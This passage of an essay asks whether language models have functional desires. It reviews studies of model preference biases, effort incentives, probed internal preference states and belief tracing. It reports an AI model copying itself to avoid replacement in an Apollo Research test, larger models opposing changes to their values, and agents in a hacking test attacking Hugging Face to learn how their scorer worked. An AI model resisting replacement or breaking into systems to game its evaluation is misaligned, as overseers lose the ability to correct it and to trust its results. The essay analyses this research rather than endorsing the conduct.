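Betley and colleagues found other biases. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight one against Google, its maker. Models also had to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user who couldn't decide. Many tended to pick the activity they had rated higher in a separate conversation, even when they could use a clock to make the choice random.

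Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy but whose objectives remain grounded in human design and use. The giraffe estimates don't fit this description very well. The user asked for accuracy, and the model's developers presumably didn't want it to favour a charity while claiming to be impartial. They probably did want it to care about good causes, so the preference may have come from its training even if this use of it did not.

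These preferences can also be weak. In another test, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. Telling it to be fair removed the bias, but the same instruction didn't work on OpenAI's Codex. Betley and colleagues say many of the biases are small, and they don't claim that the models pursue the same values in every context.

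### Will a model work harder for what it prefers?

We would doubt that the cellist had her wish if it affected only her answers to questions about cellos. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect its other work. They first asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another, and fitted utilities to their choices much as Mazeika and colleagues had. The utilities predicted the models' choices between further pairs with 94 per cent accuracy on average.

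Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other named one it had ranked low. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing which outcome was attached to either.

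Zhou and Ackerman repeated this for 8,400 pairs of prompts. They also checked whether other changes to the prompt affected the writing. The table leaves out ties, so 50 per cent means the change made no difference.

| First prompt compared with second | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| Favoured outcome, disfavoured outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to try hard, no plea | 76.8% |
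| "You are a world-class essayist", "You are a skilled essayist" (or translator, and so on) | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% |

A favoured outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of any model's work on any task. The models could have done better, since a plea for effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. They did respond to some outcomes, writing worse when winning would fund something harmful, though Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

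This is the most damaging result for the idea that consistent answers reveal wants. If someone's work improved when her manager told her to try harder, but never when she had a chance to get what she said she wanted, we would begin to doubt that she wanted it. A defender could say that a conscientious charity worker writes equally good proposals for her favourite and least favourite projects, but that would not explain why her work improved only when she was told to try harder.

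Preferences also fail to carry over from questions to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers about their preferences to predict how the same models would play. It looked only at the last round, when there is nothing left to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would win for itself.

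Some of Betley and colleagues' evidence points the other way. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The difference may be that completing the transfer directly benefits the recipient, just as a suitable estimate of giraffe spots directly triggers the donation. In the writing competition, the model could help its favoured outcome only by writing better to raise its chance of winning. Zhou and Ackerman report that earlier work by Slama and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Perhaps these preferences affect behaviour mainly when the favoured outcome is one step away, which would still be functional desire, though a rather short-sighted kind.

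### A preference inside the network

So far the evidence has come from behaviour, but functional desire is an internal state. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a state in two models whose internals can be inspected, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They measured which tasks each model preferred, then tried to predict those preferences from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network just after it had read a task. They fitted the weights on 4,000 tasks and tested them on 1,000 others. The correlation between predicted and measured preferences was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

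A correlation like this might reflect only the topics of the tasks, so the researchers also changed the network's internal numbers directly. The list of weights defines a direction in the space of these numbers. The researchers shifted the numbers in that direction while Gemma read about one task, and in the opposite direction while it read about the other. The probability that Gemma chose a given task went from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, depending on the direction of the shift. A shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

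This is probably the most direct evidence that a present model has functional desires. The state represents how favourable a task is, and changing it changes what the model does. It also ranks options, so it comes close to what List means by a desire. But its effect on choices between tasks doesn't show that it would keep a model working towards a distant goal.

The state also depends on the role the model is playing. When Gilg and colleagues told the models to play an evil character, the character's preferences tended to be the opposite of the usual helpful assistant's. Gemma's internal score was 4.52 points lower for harmful tasks than for harmless ones when it played the assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it played the evil character. The network thus used at least some of the same machinery to favour opposite things. The researchers looked for an underlying preference that stayed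 the same across all the roles and found no clear sign of one.

A barrister may similarly judge an argument by how much it helps her client, and reverse her judgement the next week when she represents the other side. She also has wants that don't change with her clients, such as winning cases or getting paid. If the agent is the language model behind all its characters, we don't yet know of any want that stays the same across them. But perhaps the agent is the assistant that developers trained the model to be. Its preferences could then be its own while it lasts, even though a prompt can replace it with another character. What the evidence shows about wants therefore depends partly on what we take the agent to be.

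Davidson's account also requires a belief. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) told models falsehoods and studied how the models processed them. One prompt cited the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as saying that Fiat makes the Infiniti QX, a Nissan car, and then asked who makes it. While the model reasoned, the researchers copied its internal states into another run of the same model and had that run describe them. They then counted how often the descriptions mentioned "Nissan" and "Fiat".

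The models' final answer tended to be the one that had appeared more often. Strengthening one of the two answers inside Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B changed the final answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases. The models could also often predict, at better than chance, which answer was dominant inside them.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use the word "beliefs" fairly loosely, applying it to these states because of their role in producing an answer. A detective can keep thinking about a suspect without concluding that the suspect is guilty, and a state from which we can read "Fiat" need not amount to believing that Fiat made the car. The experiment is also about beliefs, not wants, so it supports only half of Davidson's pair.

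### Would a machine want to survive?

Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in London in July 2025 about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server when it learned that a new version would replace it. He said that it really didn't want anyone to shut it down. Quanta Magazine compared his story with the transcripts of a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Apollo's instructions had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. The chatbot then read that the company was replacing it because the company no longer shared this aim. (Hinton told the magazine that his own source was a paragraph in the Claude 4 system card.)

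A chatbot that avoids replacement under those instructions is more or less following them. Its goal came from them, so the test gives no evidence of a spontaneous wish to survive.

Hinton also argues, independently of this test, that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks this rests on a mistaken picture of intelligence. If you ask someone to get you a cup of coffee, they don't start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them.

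Mitchell is right that intelligent agents don't have to pursue one goal without limit. But the person fetching the coffee still looks before she crosses the road. She would also turn back if you told her you no longer wanted it, because she was trying to do what you wanted, not to get coffee whatever happened. Hinton describes one reason for a capable machine to avoid shutdown, but whether the machine acts on it depends on its other aims. The chatbot was told to ignore everything else, in the words "nothing else matters".

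Other evidence about survival is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, though they add that this doesn't show that present models resist such changes. Mikaelson and colleagues found few coherent trade-offs involving threats such as shutdown and deletion, but they also cite a report of advanced models resisting shutdown. Quanta's essay, published in April 2026, concludes that today's systems show no evidence of a will to survive or of any goals or desires of their own. Its conclusion about survival is more reasonable than its conclusion about desires in general, which is too strong given what researchers reported in the following months.

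A different objection comes from the enactive view. Di Paolo, who imagined the "free artifact", thinks that a being that really cared about its existence would put survival before any task, so survival would have to be its core goal rather than a subgoal. According to the essay, Hinton's argument therefore fails.

Hinton and Di Paolo are talking about different kinds of appetite. Someone driving a hired car to the airport keeps enough petrol in it to get there, but doesn't care what happens to the car after she returns it. A machine that avoided shutdown only to finish a report would treat itself the same way. Di Paolo is right that this would not be a need, and that the machine would not care about existing for its own sake. But Hinton is predicting how machines will behave, and a functional desire to stay switched on until the work was done would be enough to make him right.

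### Long tasks and stubbornness

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares claimed that skill at long tasks goes with wanting things "in the behaviorist sense", that is, persisting with one target despite obstacles. He argued that the world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan a long project completely in advance, so a system can finish one only if it keeps noticing obstacles and finding ways round them. He did not think the system had to want what its developers trained it to do.

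When Soares wrote this, language models were bad at long tasks and didn't seem to want much. They have since become much better at them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what its tests can measure. A system could hardly complete tasks that long without recovering from failed attempts. The best agents of 2026 therefore do want things, in Soares's sense, while they work, though this follows almost directly from his definition.

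It is less clear that present AI systems want anything for longer than a task lasts. If the programmer asks the coding system for a faster website tomorrow, it will work on that as persistently as it worked on passing tests today. If a user can change what a system wants by typing a new request, the system is a very adaptable tool.

The request given to an agent doesn't always determine what it pursues. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), METR judged that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

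A student who breaks into a school office to find out how the examiners award marks probably wants a better mark. Similarly, the agents may have wanted to understand the scorer as a means of doing well, which was a goal people had given them. This supports Soares's claim that a capable system will persistently pursue a target, which may not be the one its developers intended. The motive METR describes is a functional desire with no obvious connection to survival. To show that understanding the scorer had become a goal of the agents' own, someone would have to find them still pursuing it in unscored work.
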